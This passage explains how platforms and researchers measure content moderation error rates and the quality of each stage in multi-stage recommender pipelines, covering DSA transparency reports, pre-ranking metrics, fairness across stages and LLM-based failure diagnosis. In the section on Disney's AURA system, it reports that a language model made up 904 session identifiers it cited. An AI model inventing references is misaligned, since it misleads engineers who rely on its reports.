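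Appeals data can make the same system look very inaccurate or nearly perfect, depending on whether reversals are counted as a share of appeals or of all actions. On Google Shopping, users in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions in the first half of 2025, and Google reversed 71% of the appealed actions it had finished reviewing. That means it reversed fewer than 0.05% of all automated actions. The true error rate could be far below 71%, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, but far above 0.05%, because many people don't appeal.

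On Google Maps, appeals changed 0.26% of automated removals of allegedly defamatory reviews, while random samples of all contributions suggested that about 12% of automated decisions were wrong. The two figures cover different decisions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that appeals miss most mistakes.

Outside appeals have the same problem with selection, and another with missing evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that checks whether platforms' decisions follow their own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026:

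| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision | 1,714 |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the decision | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Including default decisions would raise the figure to 88%, but those decisions show only that the platform didn't send the content. The default decisions were mostly about suspended accounts. The centre saw the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it overturned only 35% of those suspensions.

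The overturn rate was 52% for content that platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up. These rates show that many disputed decisions are hard to defend under the platform's own rules. People chose which cases to bring, so the rates can't be applied to all moderation decisions.

### Demotion

Users can see when their video has disappeared, but if it just gets fewer views, they may have no way of knowing whether the platform demoted it or people weren't interested. Outsiders know even less, because no public record identifies which posts a platform has demoted. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demotion only in March 2026.

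EU rules require platforms to publish how many times they demoted content, but cutting a post's audience by 5% counts the same as cutting it by 95%. The count covers content that is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. YouTube also recommends content less when it comes close to breaking a rule, and the count may leave out demotions of this kind.

Prevalence captures some of the benefit of demoting posts, since it falls when fewer people see a violating post, even if the post stays up. It does not capture the harm to people whose harmless posts the platform demotes by mistake. To measure that harm, a platform could randomly exempt some of the posts it would otherwise demote, compare their views with those of the demoted posts, and have people check how many posts in each group were harmless.

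### Reports under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation. Platforms used to report in different formats. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard template, and the first reports to use it covered July to December 2025. A second round followed in August 2026.

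*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first round of reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The platforms reported the figures in the first three columns. The last column is calculated from them and shows how common violations must have been in each platform's data, if all three figures come from the same data.

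| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
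| YouTube (without ads) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | unclear |

Every error is either a missed violation or a false alarm. For each violating item in TikTok's data, there were 0.062 missed violations and 0.023 false alarms, or 0.085 errors in total. Since 8.2% of all decisions were errors, violating items must have made up 0.082/0.085 = 96% of the data.

Facebook's recall of 52% and TikTok's 94% probably measure different things. Facebook seems to have looked for rare violations among ordinary posts. TikTok's data contained almost nothing but violations, perhaps because it came from posts that its systems or users had already flagged. Such data leaves out violations that nobody noticed. The template may have encouraged this, because it specifies recall "for automatically removed content", which by definition excludes everything the system missed.

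Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would mean an accuracy of at least about 90%.

YouTube's figure for recall would mean that its automated systems catch about three in every 2,000 violations, while its separate figure for ads is 99.96%. The low figure matches YouTube's violative view rate for the second quarter of 2025, 0.14–0.15%, so YouTube may have entered a share of views where the template asks for recall, though neither Google nor Trujillo and colleagues say so.

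Accuracy is also hard to compare across languages. The template asks for accuracy in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only two of the eight platforms, Facebook and Instagram, covered them all. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, so their figures for Belgium can't separate Dutch from French. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Even simple counts are unreliable. Platforms must also send the Commission's public database a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, so the number of statements should match the number of actions in their reports. These are the numbers of actions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms:

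| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The reported number of moderation decisions on YouTube differs by a factor of more than 170 depending on the source. This complicates the European Commission's claim, in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), that people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which source was more accurate, or whether the platforms had made mistakes or just counted differently.

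Comparisons over time can also mislead when reports count different things. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025. The 258.7 million actions in its next report can include demotions, warnings and account suspensions as well as removals, so the higher figure doesn't show that TikTok removed nine times as many items.

The share of views that go to violating content would be more useful for comparing what people see. The template has a free-text field for this share and for an estimate of how many views violating content gets before the platform acts, but it sets no standard method for sampling views and no common definition of a violation. Platforms also have different rules, so one that bans more could report a higher prevalence than a rival even if their users saw the same posts.

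## Measuring the quality of each pipeline stage

Most of the metrics so far describe what reaches the user. If a feed is dull, they don't show whether retrieval missed the good videos or ranking placed them too low. Engineers therefore also score each stage separately, using a metric that fits its purpose.

### Keeping good items and ordering them

Suppose pre-ranking receives six videos and passes four on to ranking. The user would like videos A and B but not c, d, e or f. Two pre-ranking models order them differently:

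| | Order of the six videos | AUC | Liked videos among the four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A, c, d, e, B, f | 0.63 | 1 of 2 |
| Model 2 | c, d, A, B, e, f | 0.50 | 2 of 2 |

Model 1 has the better AUC, but it drops B, a liked video that later stages cannot recover. Model 2 orders the videos no better than chance, but it keeps both liked videos, and the ranking stage will re-sort the four it receives. An early stage therefore needs a metric that ignores order within the set it passes on, such as recall at the size of that set. The last stages determine what the user sees first, so a metric that depends on order, such as nDCG, suits them better.

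Kuaishou's pipeline, which produced the RecFlow dataset, has six stages:

| Stage | Videos passed on | Share of its candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8,000 | under 0.01% |
| Pre-ranking | 3,000 | 38% |
| Coarse ranking | 500 | 17% |
| Ranking | 120 | 24% |
| Re-ranking | 10 | 8% |
| Edge ranking | 6 | 60% |

Coarse ranking is in effect a second round of pre-ranking. It has to score 3,000 videos per request but is usually trained only on the six or fewer that the user saw, so it has little information about the nearly 89% of videos in the dataset that were never shown to anyone.

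Li and colleagues retrained a coarse-ranking model on dropped videos as well as shown ones, using full-stage learning to rank (explained below). Recall at 100 rose from 0.271 to 0.475, while AUC fell from 0.718 to 0.473, which is worse than guessing. The metrics moved in opposite directions because the researchers computed AUC only on videos that users had seen. Those videos had already passed all six stages, and distinguishing between them is mostly the job of the later stages. By a rough calculation, the test had about 435 candidates per request, so picking 100 at random would have given a recall of about 0.23. The original model was not much better than that at its real task, despite its respectable AUC.

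RecFlow is no longer the only public dataset of this kind. *Not All Candidates are Created Equal* (2026) introduced *ToutiaoRec*, which also records items and their ranks at all stages.

A more direct way to test a stage is to show users what it rejected. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this on a large short-video platform in *Full Stage Learning to Rank*. They took videos that had reached different stages in earlier requests and put them straight into users' feeds. Users clicked on 29% of the videos that had got no further than the first stage, compared with 56% of those that had reached the last. The pipeline was removing worse videos on average, but users would have welcomed many of them, so an offline test that counts every rejected video as irrelevant mislabels many. Engineers can also check whether a stage drops one group of content more often than another by comparing the groups'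 survival rates.

### A hit rate that is always 1

Recall based on purchases made through search can't show how good a live pre-ranking model is, as engineers at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, explained in 2023. Taobao's search engine retrieves hundreds of thousands of products for a query, and pre-ranking passes about 3,000 of them on to ranking. An obvious way to measure the quality of that set is recall at k, also called the hit rate, with purchases as the relevant items and k equal to the size of the set. But people can buy a product through search only if search shows it, and search can show it only if it survived pre-ranking. Every purchase in the search log is therefore among the live model's 3,000 items, so its hit rate is always 1, however bad the model is.

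A new model can at best tie with the live one on this metric, because users could buy only the items that the live model selected. Suppose users bought 80 items through search, and a new model would have kept 76 of them. Its hit rate is 0.95, compared with 1 for the live model, so it appears to be worse. But it may have replaced the other four with products that users would have liked more. *Rethinking the Role of Pre-ranking in Large-scale E-Commerce Searching System* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the metric measures only how far a model's selection differs from the live model's.

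Engineers usually avoid the problem by choosing a much smaller k, such as 100. The live model then no longer gets a perfect score automatically, but the metric leaves out most of the items that pre-ranking passes on, and the selection bias remains. RecFlow's recall figures have the same bias, because every video that users watched had passed Kuaishou's own coarse ranking. Some of the improvement from 0.271 to 0.475 may reflect closer agreement with the existing pipeline.

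### Adding purchases from the rest of the app

Taobao's solution, the All-Scenario Hitrate, also counts purchases that users made elsewhere in the app, such as through recommendations or adverts. Search may have dropped some of these products, so the live model no longer automatically scores 1.

These purchases have no search query attached, so the engineers match them with queries from the same user. They keep a match only if the product is relevant enough to the query, because someone might search for "iPhone" and later buy apples from a recommendation, and that purchase doesn't measure the quality of the search. If several queries fit, they use the latest one before the purchase.

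Suppose users also bought 20 matching products outside search. The live model had kept nine of them, and the new model would have kept 17. Pooling all users for simplicity, the scores are:

| | Live model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Search purchases kept, out of 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Other purchases kept, out of 20 | 9 | 17 |
| Hit rate, search purchases only | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| All-Scenario Hitrate | 0.89 | 0.93 |

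The new model now comes out ahead.

Zhang and colleagues compared the metric with the results of live tests. They trained several versions of a new pre-ranking model, which differed in whether the training data included items that had failed to reach the user:

| Pre-ranking model | All-Scenario Hitrate at 3,000 | AUC | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85.5% | 90.1% | – |
| New, trained on shown items only | 87.3% | 89.4% | +0.3% |
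| New, plus items dropped by pre-ranking | 90.4% | 87.5% | +0.8% |
| New, plus items dropped after pre-ranking | 91.1% | 88.9% | +1.0% |
| New, plus both | 92.5% | 87.1% | +1.2% |

Hit rate ranks the five models in the same order as sales. AUC ranks nine of the ten pairs backwards, so an engineer who relied on it would have kept the old model.

Another live test compared the two kinds of hit rate. Judged on search purchases alone, the larger ranking model was better than the new pre-ranking model at picking any number of items up to about 3,000. This suggested that pre-ranking should pass 3,000 items to the ranking model. Judged on all purchases, the ranking model was better only up to about 2,000, which suggested that pre-ranking should pass fewer. Over 30 days, passing 2,500 items produced 0.3% more sales than passing 3,000.

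The All-Scenario Hitrate doesn't capture everything that matters, however. One version of the model matched the best version's hit rate of 92.5% but raised sales by 0.9% instead of 1.2%. Unlike the best version, it had not learned from the ranking model's predictions for items that users saw, and its AUC was two percentage points lower. It seems to have kept equally good products but made it less likely that the ranking model would choose them.

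The metric is also affected by the selection bias of Taobao's other recommenders, since nobody can buy a product that no part of the app shows. A company whose users find everything through one feed has no purchases from outside that feed to add.

### The Ranking Consistency Score

Engineers can also measure whether two stages agree. In *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage*, Gu and Sheng (2022) illustrate the problem with three adverts. Both stages score an advert by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the predicted click rate, but they use different models to predict clicks:

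| Advert | Bid | Click rate (pre-ranking) | Score (pre-ranking) | Click rate (ranking) | Score (ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Suppose pre-ranking keeps two adverts and the page has room for two. Pre-ranking keeps adverts 1 and 2. If the ranking stage could have scored all three, it would have chosen adverts 3 and 2, which are the ideal winners. The Ranking Consistency Score (RCS) is the share of ideal winners that pre-ranking keeps, averaged over requests:

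RCS = average of (ideal winners kept / all ideal winners)

Only advert 2 is in both sets, so RCS is 1/2 = 0.5. The score depends on how many items pre-ranking keeps. If it kept all three adverts, RCS would be 1 however bad its predictions were.

Engineers can find the cause by replacing one component of pre-ranking at a time with its counterpart from the ranking stage. The bids are already the same, so swapping them changes nothing. If pre-ranking uses the ranking stage's click model, it keeps adverts 3 and 2 and RCS rises to 1.0, so the fault is in pre-ranking's own click model.

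Pre-ranking predicts twice as many clicks for advert 1 as ranking does, and multiplying this error by the advert's high bid leads to a wrong decision. Comparing how the two click models order the adverts would not have revealed the error, because both put advert 3 first, advert 2 second and advert 1 last.

A live system is too slow to run the ranking models on every candidate. Gu and Sheng instead sent copies of live requests to a simulator, which could take as long as it needed because no user was waiting. They tested the advertising system of a large Chinese shopping platform, where the ranking stage used a better click model and also adjusted advertisers' bids:

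| Click model in pre-ranking | Bid in pre-ranking | RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ranking's own | Advertiser's original | 64.1% |
| From the ranking stage | Advertiser's original | 95.6% |
| Pre-ranking's own | Adjusted | 85.9% |
| From the ranking stage | Adjusted | 100% |

The click model was the larger problem. But the two improvements, of 31.5 and 21.8 percentage points, add up to more than the total gap of 35.9 points, because fixing either component recovers some of the same adverts. The gap therefore can't be divided exactly between the two components.

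Of the five pre-ranking models, those with higher consistency also had higher click-through rates and revenue per impression. RCS ranged from 60.4% to 79.7%, and the most consistent model earned 5.5% more per impression than the production model. One of the five agreed less well with the ranking stage's click predictions than the production model did, but it still raised RCS to 77.2% and revenue by 5.1%. It had learned the ranking stage's final order, including the effect of the adjusted bids, so judging it by its click predictions alone would have been misleading.

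RCS treats the ranking stage as correct, so a pre-ranking model that copies all of its mistakes gets a perfect score. This is a concern because ranking models also learn mostly from shown items. At Taobao, training pre-ranking to imitate the ranking model on unshown items as well as shown ones raised AUC slightly but lowered the All-Scenario Hitrate from 92.5% to 92.0% and the sales gain from 1.2% to 1.1%. RCS is therefore good for finding disagreements between the two stages, but engineers need other evidence, such as purchases or a live test, to decide which is right.

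### Why improving one stage can worsen the whole

A stage can get better at finding what users like and still make the final result worse. Zheng and colleagues prove this with an example of four items. Suppose they are videos, and one stage passes three of them to a final stage, which shows only the video it scores highest:

| Video | Chance that the user likes it | Final stage's score |
|---|---|---|
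| A | 100% | 0.1 |
| B | 100% | 0.2 |
| C | 1% | 0.5 |
| D | 0% | 0 |

If the earlier stage sends A, B and D to the final stage, the final stage shows B, which the user likes. If engineers improve the earlier stage so that it sends the three videos the user is most likely to enjoy, it replaces D with C. The final stage then shows C, which the user almost certainly dislikes. The recall of good videos is perfect in both cases.

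The final stage is obviously at fault here, but on a large platform a different team may run it. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that each stage should choose the set of items that leads to the best final result, given how the later stages behave. Working this out exactly is impractical because an item's chance of survival depends on its competitors. If one ignores the competitors, the rule becomes simple:

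priority = chance of surviving the later stages × chance that the user likes the item

This shortcut doesn't always work. If the rule uses the final stage's scores in place of survival chances, C gets 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and D gets 0, so the rule still picks C over D and the user sees the wrong video.

Full-stage learning to rank avoids estimating the two chances separately. It labels each recorded item by how far it got, from 0 for a random item that never entered the pipeline to 5 for one the user saw and liked, then trains a model to rank items with higher labels first. In a six-day A/B test with over 20 million users in the treatment group, using the method for retrieval raised watch time by 0.18% and likes by 0.40%. These gains suggest the shortcut is useful, although it also trains early stages to rank highly whatever later stages already rank highly.

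The theory of two-stage recommenders offers another way to divide responsibility. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, use regret, the difference in value between the best available item and the one the system shows. They split it into two parts:

total regret = (best item overall − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)

Retrieval's share of the regret is the difference in value between the best item in the catalogue and the best candidate, and ranking's share is the difference between the best candidate and the item shown. If the best video in the catalogue is worth 1.0 to the user, the best candidate 0.8 and the video shown 0.5, retrieval accounts for 0.2 of the regret and ranking for 0.3.

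In experiments with Amazon product data, retrieval caused most of the regret when few retrieval models supplied candidates, and ranking caused most of it when many did. This makes sense because about 10% of the items were correct answers. Ten retrieval models choosing at random from separate pools would find at least one correct item about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), so the ranker would often have a good candidate to choose.

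Adding candidates doesn't help if training causes a retrieval model to miss the best item every time. Hron and colleagues construct a case with three items, worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One retrieval model always proposes item 1, and another has to choose between items 2 and 3. The second model can use only two facts about each item:

| Item | Value | First fact | Second fact | Prediction after training on all items | Prediction after training on items 2 and 3 |
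|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | −0.375 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |

This model represents item 1 as the exact opposite of item 3. If it trains on all three items, it has to use the same weight on the second fact for both. The best weight is 1 for item 3 and −0.25 for item 1, so the best compromise is their average, 0.375. With that weight, the model proposes item 2, and the best item never reaches the ranker. Training the model only on the items it can propose solves the problem.

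Training on a model's own items isn't a general solution, because in other cases it fails and training on all items works. Hron and colleagues prove that either method can leave a system with errors that more data won't fix. Their proof uses simple models and deliberately unfavourable examples, so it shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are. *CASP* (2026) proves a similar result for any first stage that selects by a stand-in score instead of by how much value the later stages can get from its selection.

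A good change to an early stage often has a smaller effect in practice than offline tests suggest. *PAIR* (2026) reports that a new retrieval model at LinkedIn raised click-through rate by 7.5%, but its offline gain was much larger. The ranker and product rules had filtered the model's candidates before users saw them.

Removing a stage altogether can show whether it helps. Chen, Hou and Rui (2026), in *When Rerankers Work Together*, tested this on search for a language model, which had to answer questions from long texts. A cheap model, an expensive model or both in sequence selected up to 30% of each text:

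| Selection | Needed evidence kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive model only | 51% | 21.5% |
| Cheap model, then expensive model | 73% | 28.5% |
| Cheap model only | 86% | 31.5% |

The cheap model did better alone than in sequence with the expensive one, which discarded evidence that the cheap model had kept. Comparing the sequence only with the expensive model alone would have hidden this, because the sequence did clearly better. With a different expensive model, the sequence and the cheap model alone gave about the same share of correct answers. Engineers therefore need to test a pipeline with each stage removed in turn, including the most sophisticated one.

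### Training the stages together

If stages work badly together because engineers train them separately, engineers can train them jointly instead. They can also replace the stages with a single generative model, which leaves fewer intermediate results to measure. *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (2025) trained retrieval and ranking together on RecFlow and achieved the best recall for the whole sequence, but didn't lead on every metric for the separate stages.

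*UniRec*, by Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Kuaishou, focuses on the formulas that combine predicted clicks, likes and other reactions into one score. When the researchers tried many sets of weights for pre-ranking on 10,000 requests, some produced closer agreement with ranking than the ranking stage's own weights did. The same formula can produce different orders in the two stages because they make predictions of different quality about different candidates.

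UniRec instead trains a separate formula for each stage but lets them share some of what they learn. It also rewards pre-ranking for ordering videos as ranking does. Kong and colleagues compared it with four other methods on one day of RecFlow data:

| Method | AUC within requests (ranking) | Kendall's tau between stages | "ASH" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.611 | 0.48 | 0.981 |
| EMER | 0.616 | −0.04 | 0.857 |
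| UMRE | 0.610 | 0.45 | 0.973 |
| COPR | 0.609 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| UniRec | 0.633 | 0.60 | 0.993 |

UniRec had the best results on all three measures. EMER, which trains only the ranking stage's formula, came second on AUC even though its order had almost nothing in common with pre-ranking's. A stage can therefore rank well without agreeing with the other. RecFlow doesn't include Kuaishou's own predictions, so the researchers trained substitute models for both stages, and the results may differ somewhat from the real pipeline's.

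In the last column, "ASH" means the share of the ranking stage's top 10 videos that are in pre-ranking's top 50. Like RCS, it measures overlap, and it doesn't involve purchases or activity elsewhere in an app. Taobao uses the same abbreviation for a different metric, the All-Scenario Hitrate, so UniRec's 99.3% can't be compared with Taobao's 92.5%. A high overlap score is also easy to get, since EMER scored 85.7% with almost no agreement between its stages. Kendall's tau distinguishes the methods much better.

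UniRec also did well in a live test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic. In the ninth week, total watch time was 0.675% higher and the number of active users 0.189% higher than with the production system.

However, rewarding agreement too heavily made ranking less accurate. In offline tests on Kuaishou's own data, making the reward five times as large lowered the ranking stage's AUC from about 0.785 to 0.769. Joint training also made both stages favour long videos, a familiar bias of watch time. Videos of five minutes or more became 25% more common in the final ranking without a correction that compares videos of similar length, and 3.2% more common with it. Two stages with the same bias can agree perfectly, so engineers need to check for such shifts separately.

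## Tracing a failure to the stage that caused it

If new creators get few views, or a feed covers only two or three topics, a score for the whole system can show the problem but not which stage caused it. Engineers can look for that stage by counting how many items from the affected group enter and leave each one.

### Input share and survival rate

A group's input share is the fraction of a stage's candidates that belong to the group. The group's survival rate is the fraction of its candidates that the stage keeps. The table shows average counts per request for an invented video app where new creators made 30% of the catalogue.

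| Stage | New creators' videos among the candidates | Input share | Survival rate, new creators | Survival rate, others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 30,000 of 100,000 | 30% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.91 |
| Pre-ranking | 560 of 2,000 | 28% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 0.90 |
| Ranking | 104 of 400 | 26% | 4.8% | 15.2% | 0.32 |
| Re-ranking | 5 of 50 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |

One of the ten videos users see is by a new creator. Most of the loss happens at ranking, where new creators' share falls from 26% to 10%. Re-ranking, which produces the final page, treats both groups alike. The ratios multiply to 0.26, so a new creator's video is about a quarter as likely to reach the user as any other video. If ranking had also treated both groups alike, new creators would have had about 26% of the final places.

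New creators' videos may be worse than others, so a low survival rate doesn't prove that a stage is making mistakes. A fairer comparison includes only videos that users would like, and identifying these requires showing users a random sample of the rejected videos. Equal survival rates can also hide a problem. If retrieval lets through only the best videos by new creators, these should survive ranking more often than the rest, so an equal rate may mean that ranking is underrating them.

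Engineers can trace a loss of variety in a similar way, but they have to allow for the shrinking list, because ten videos can't cover as many topics as 400 can. If the candidates are spread evenly over 20 topics, ten videos picked at random would cover about eight of them. A stage that picks ten videos on only three topics has reduced variety by much more than the shorter list would by itself.

### Where Pinterest lost fresh content

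*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a platform for finding and saving images, used its logs to see where it was losing fresh content. The analysis looked at recent uploads with too few reactions for the system to predict their appeal reliably.

Fresh images were lost at different stages in two parts of the platform. On Related Pins, which recommends images similar to the one a user is viewing, retrieval returned fresh images at about the same rate as older ones, but ranking placed most of the fresh ones too low to be shown. On Search, during the same period, the losses began at retrieval.

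The low survival rate on Search could also have meant that Pinterest had too few fresh images relevant to people's queries. To check this, the engineers took a small sample of queries, fetched far more fresh images than the live system would, and scored them with Pinterest's relevance model. The scores showed that relevant fresh images were available, so retrieval had been missing them. This check depends on the accuracy of the relevance model, but that model relies mostly on an image's content, so it is less biased against new images than the models that predict engagement, which rely heavily on past reactions.

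Some causes were specific to one stage. One retrieval method followed links between images and the boards where users had saved them, which favoured older images because they were on more boards. Ranking models tended to predict too little engagement for fresh images and too much for old ones. To counter this, the engineers randomly hid past engagement from the models during training, so they learned to rely more on content.

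Pinterest first worked on getting more fresh images into the pipeline, but ranking later became the bigger bottleneck. On Related Pins, a dedicated pool of fresh candidates raised engagement with little-seen images by 17%, and better ranking features raised it by 19%. These figures add up gains from separate launches, so they don't show how much of the problem each stage caused. A fix that works in one place may fail in another. Making the models give closer scores to old and new images that are similar helped on Related Pins, but a strong version of the same method made Search results less relevant.

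### When fair components make an unfair whole

Once engineers know that ranking is responsible, they still have to find out which part of it is at fault, since ranking usually combines several predictions. Testing each prediction separately can miss the problem. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, a paper by Google researchers first released in 2019, show this with four books. The system multiplies the predicted click rate by the predicted rating:

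| Book | Author | Click score | Rating score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 4 | White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Suppose the page has room for two books. Ranking by clicks alone would show books 2 and 4, and ranking by ratings alone would show books 1 and 3, so each group would get one place either way. Ranking by the product of the two scores shows books 3 and 4, both by white authors, because multiplication favours books that do moderately well on both scores over books that do very well on one and badly on the other.

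Wang and colleagues prove that fair components give a fair whole under certain conditions. They count a component as fair if the median of the logarithms of its scores is the same for both groups, and they define exposure by placement in the top or bottom half of the list. Taking logarithms turns multiplication of the scores into addition. Medians don't generally add up the way means do, but the two are equal when a distribution is symmetric. So if the logarithms of each component's scores and their sums are symmetric within each group, component medians that are equal across groups guarantee equal medians for the final score.

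The four books don't meet this definition of fairness. Both groups have a median score of 0.25 in each column, but the median of the logarithms corresponds to a score of 0.20 for the non-white authors and 0.24 for the white authors.

How well a correction works also depends on the relationship between the components. In a simulation with 1,000 items per group, one group started with an exposure advantage equal to 53% of the total. When the two components were independent, matching the groups' scores on both reduced the gap to about 4%. In a second simulation, items in the disadvantaged group that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other, so few of them could get a high combined score. The same correction reduced the gap only from 54% to 25%.

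The researchers also tested a large live recommender with three components, one predicting clicks and two predicting satisfaction. They took pairs of items from different groups where the user had clicked one item, and checked whether the system had scored that item higher. It had in 74% of pairs when the clicked item belonged to one group but only 59% when it belonged to the other, a gap of 15.5 percentage points.

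They first simulated a correction by adjusting the recorded scores, which is similar to swapping in a better model for one component. Later they retrained the components with a penalty for treating the groups differently:

| Component corrected | Gap in the simulation | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | – |
| Clicks | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.121 | 0.067 |
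| All three | 0.022 | 0.013 |

Correcting every component separately removed most of the gap in practice, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. Wang and colleagues also recommend using the simulation to decide which component to correct first, but it was a poor guide here. The second satisfaction model looked the least useful to correct in the simulation and turned out to be the most useful. The data had changed slightly between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference.

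Correcting only one component can increase the overall bias. If one prediction favours a group and another puts it at a disadvantage, the two biases may cancel out, and removing one leaves the other with nothing to offset it.

### Guaranteeing enough candidates

A shortage that arises at retrieval is especially harmful because no later stage can repair it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang and Joachims, 2022) adds that fairness methods for ranking typically allocate exposure according to the candidates they receive, so they preserve any imbalance among those candidates.

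They propose choosing the number of candidates from each group separately. The platform sets a target, such as an average of two relevant products from small businesses per request. It then uses past clicks, corrected for position bias, to estimate how many relevant products the group's top 20, 25 or 30 candidates contain. Suppose the top 20 contain an estimated 2.1 relevant products, but the true figure could be as low as 1.8. For the top 25, the estimate is 2.4 and the lower limit is 2.1. The platform should then pass 25 candidates to the next stage, because even the lower limit meets the target.

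Checking many list sizes makes it more likely that at least one estimate will be high by chance. The better of the two rules therefore also requires the lower limit to stay above the target for every larger size considered. The platform chooses the probability, such as 90%, that the group then meets its target on average, though not necessarily in every request.

The guarantee holds even if the retrieval model is biased against small businesses. A biased model puts their relevant products further down the list, so the platform has to send more candidates to the ranking stage to reach the target. This slows ranking, which gives the platform a reason to improve the model. However, the method assumes that the platform knows how likely users were to look at each item, that this probability was never zero, and that the longest list considered contains enough relevant items.

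Wang and Joachims tested the method with simulated clicks on 30,000 search queries from Microsoft, treating pages with no recorded clicks as the disadvantaged group. Only their two rules consistently found enough relevant pages from both groups as the researchers varied the amount of data and the accuracy of the model. Using the estimate without a safety margin failed more often for the disadvantaged group. The method doesn't correct later stages, so it wouldn't have solved the problem on Related Pins, where enough fresh images reached the ranking stage but it ranked them too low.

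### Asking language models to find the cause

Engineers have to suspect that a particular group is losing out before they can compare survival rates. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at Disney that looks for failures nobody has specified in advance. A language model reads the log of each session, including what the service showed and what the user watched, and labels the recommendations good or bad. Other language-model agents sort the bad sessions into categories, study a sample from each important category and propose a cause. Agents with access to information about the recommender's code then suggest changes for engineers to review.

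Disney ran AURA on two streaming platforms:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions read | 96,801 | 101,594 |
| Sessions labelled bad | 18,901 | 4,154 |
| Total cost | $349 | $253 |
| Quality score, first version | 15 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Quality score, improved version | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

Labelling the sessions accounted for at least 92% of the cost. The shares of bad sessions aren't comparable between platforms, because the labelling model had different instructions for each. Films and series of the wrong genre were the largest category on both, with 48% of the bad sessions on platform A and 46% on platform B. On platform A, AURA attributed the failures to a ranking model that gave too much weight to popularity.

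The quality scores are weak evidence that such explanations are right. Two language models graded the output on 25 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a proposed cause names a specific component and whether the files mentioned in a suggested change exist. A wrong explanation could easily meet both of these criteria. Kim and colleagues have not yet carried out an independent human audit.

The AURA paper describes its explanations as hypotheses and states that AURA "does not deliver formal causal inference". Session logs record what happened under one version of the recommender. A page full of the wrong genre looks the same whether retrieval never found the right films or ranking placed them too low. To tell these apart, engineers would have to inspect the candidates at each stage, or change one component and see whether the failures become rarer.

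Disney tried this with two changes meant to fix the genre problem on platform B. Neither improved ranking in the 1,911 affected sessions, and overall metrics moved by no more than about 0.1%. This is evidence against the proposed cause but doesn't refute it, because the changes may have been badly designed and the tests were offline. In an early run, a language model also made up 904 of the session identifiers it cited, so the software now deletes any identifier that isn't in the original data. AURA therefore seems useful for suggesting where to look, as long as engineers test its suggestions by other means.

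### When one model replaces the stages

Engineers can't compute survival rates in the usual way when a single generative model has replaced the stages. *OneSearch* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that replaced retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking in product search at Kuaishou. Each product has a five-token code, and the model generates the codes of the products it recommends one token at a time. After each token, it keeps the 512 most promising partial codes and drops the rest, a procedure called beam search.

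In an A/B test, OneSearch raised orders by 3.2% when a separate model helped select the final results, but the change was not statistically significant without that model. OneSearch also cut operating costs by 75%, and Kuaishou used it for half of the searches in its shopping section.

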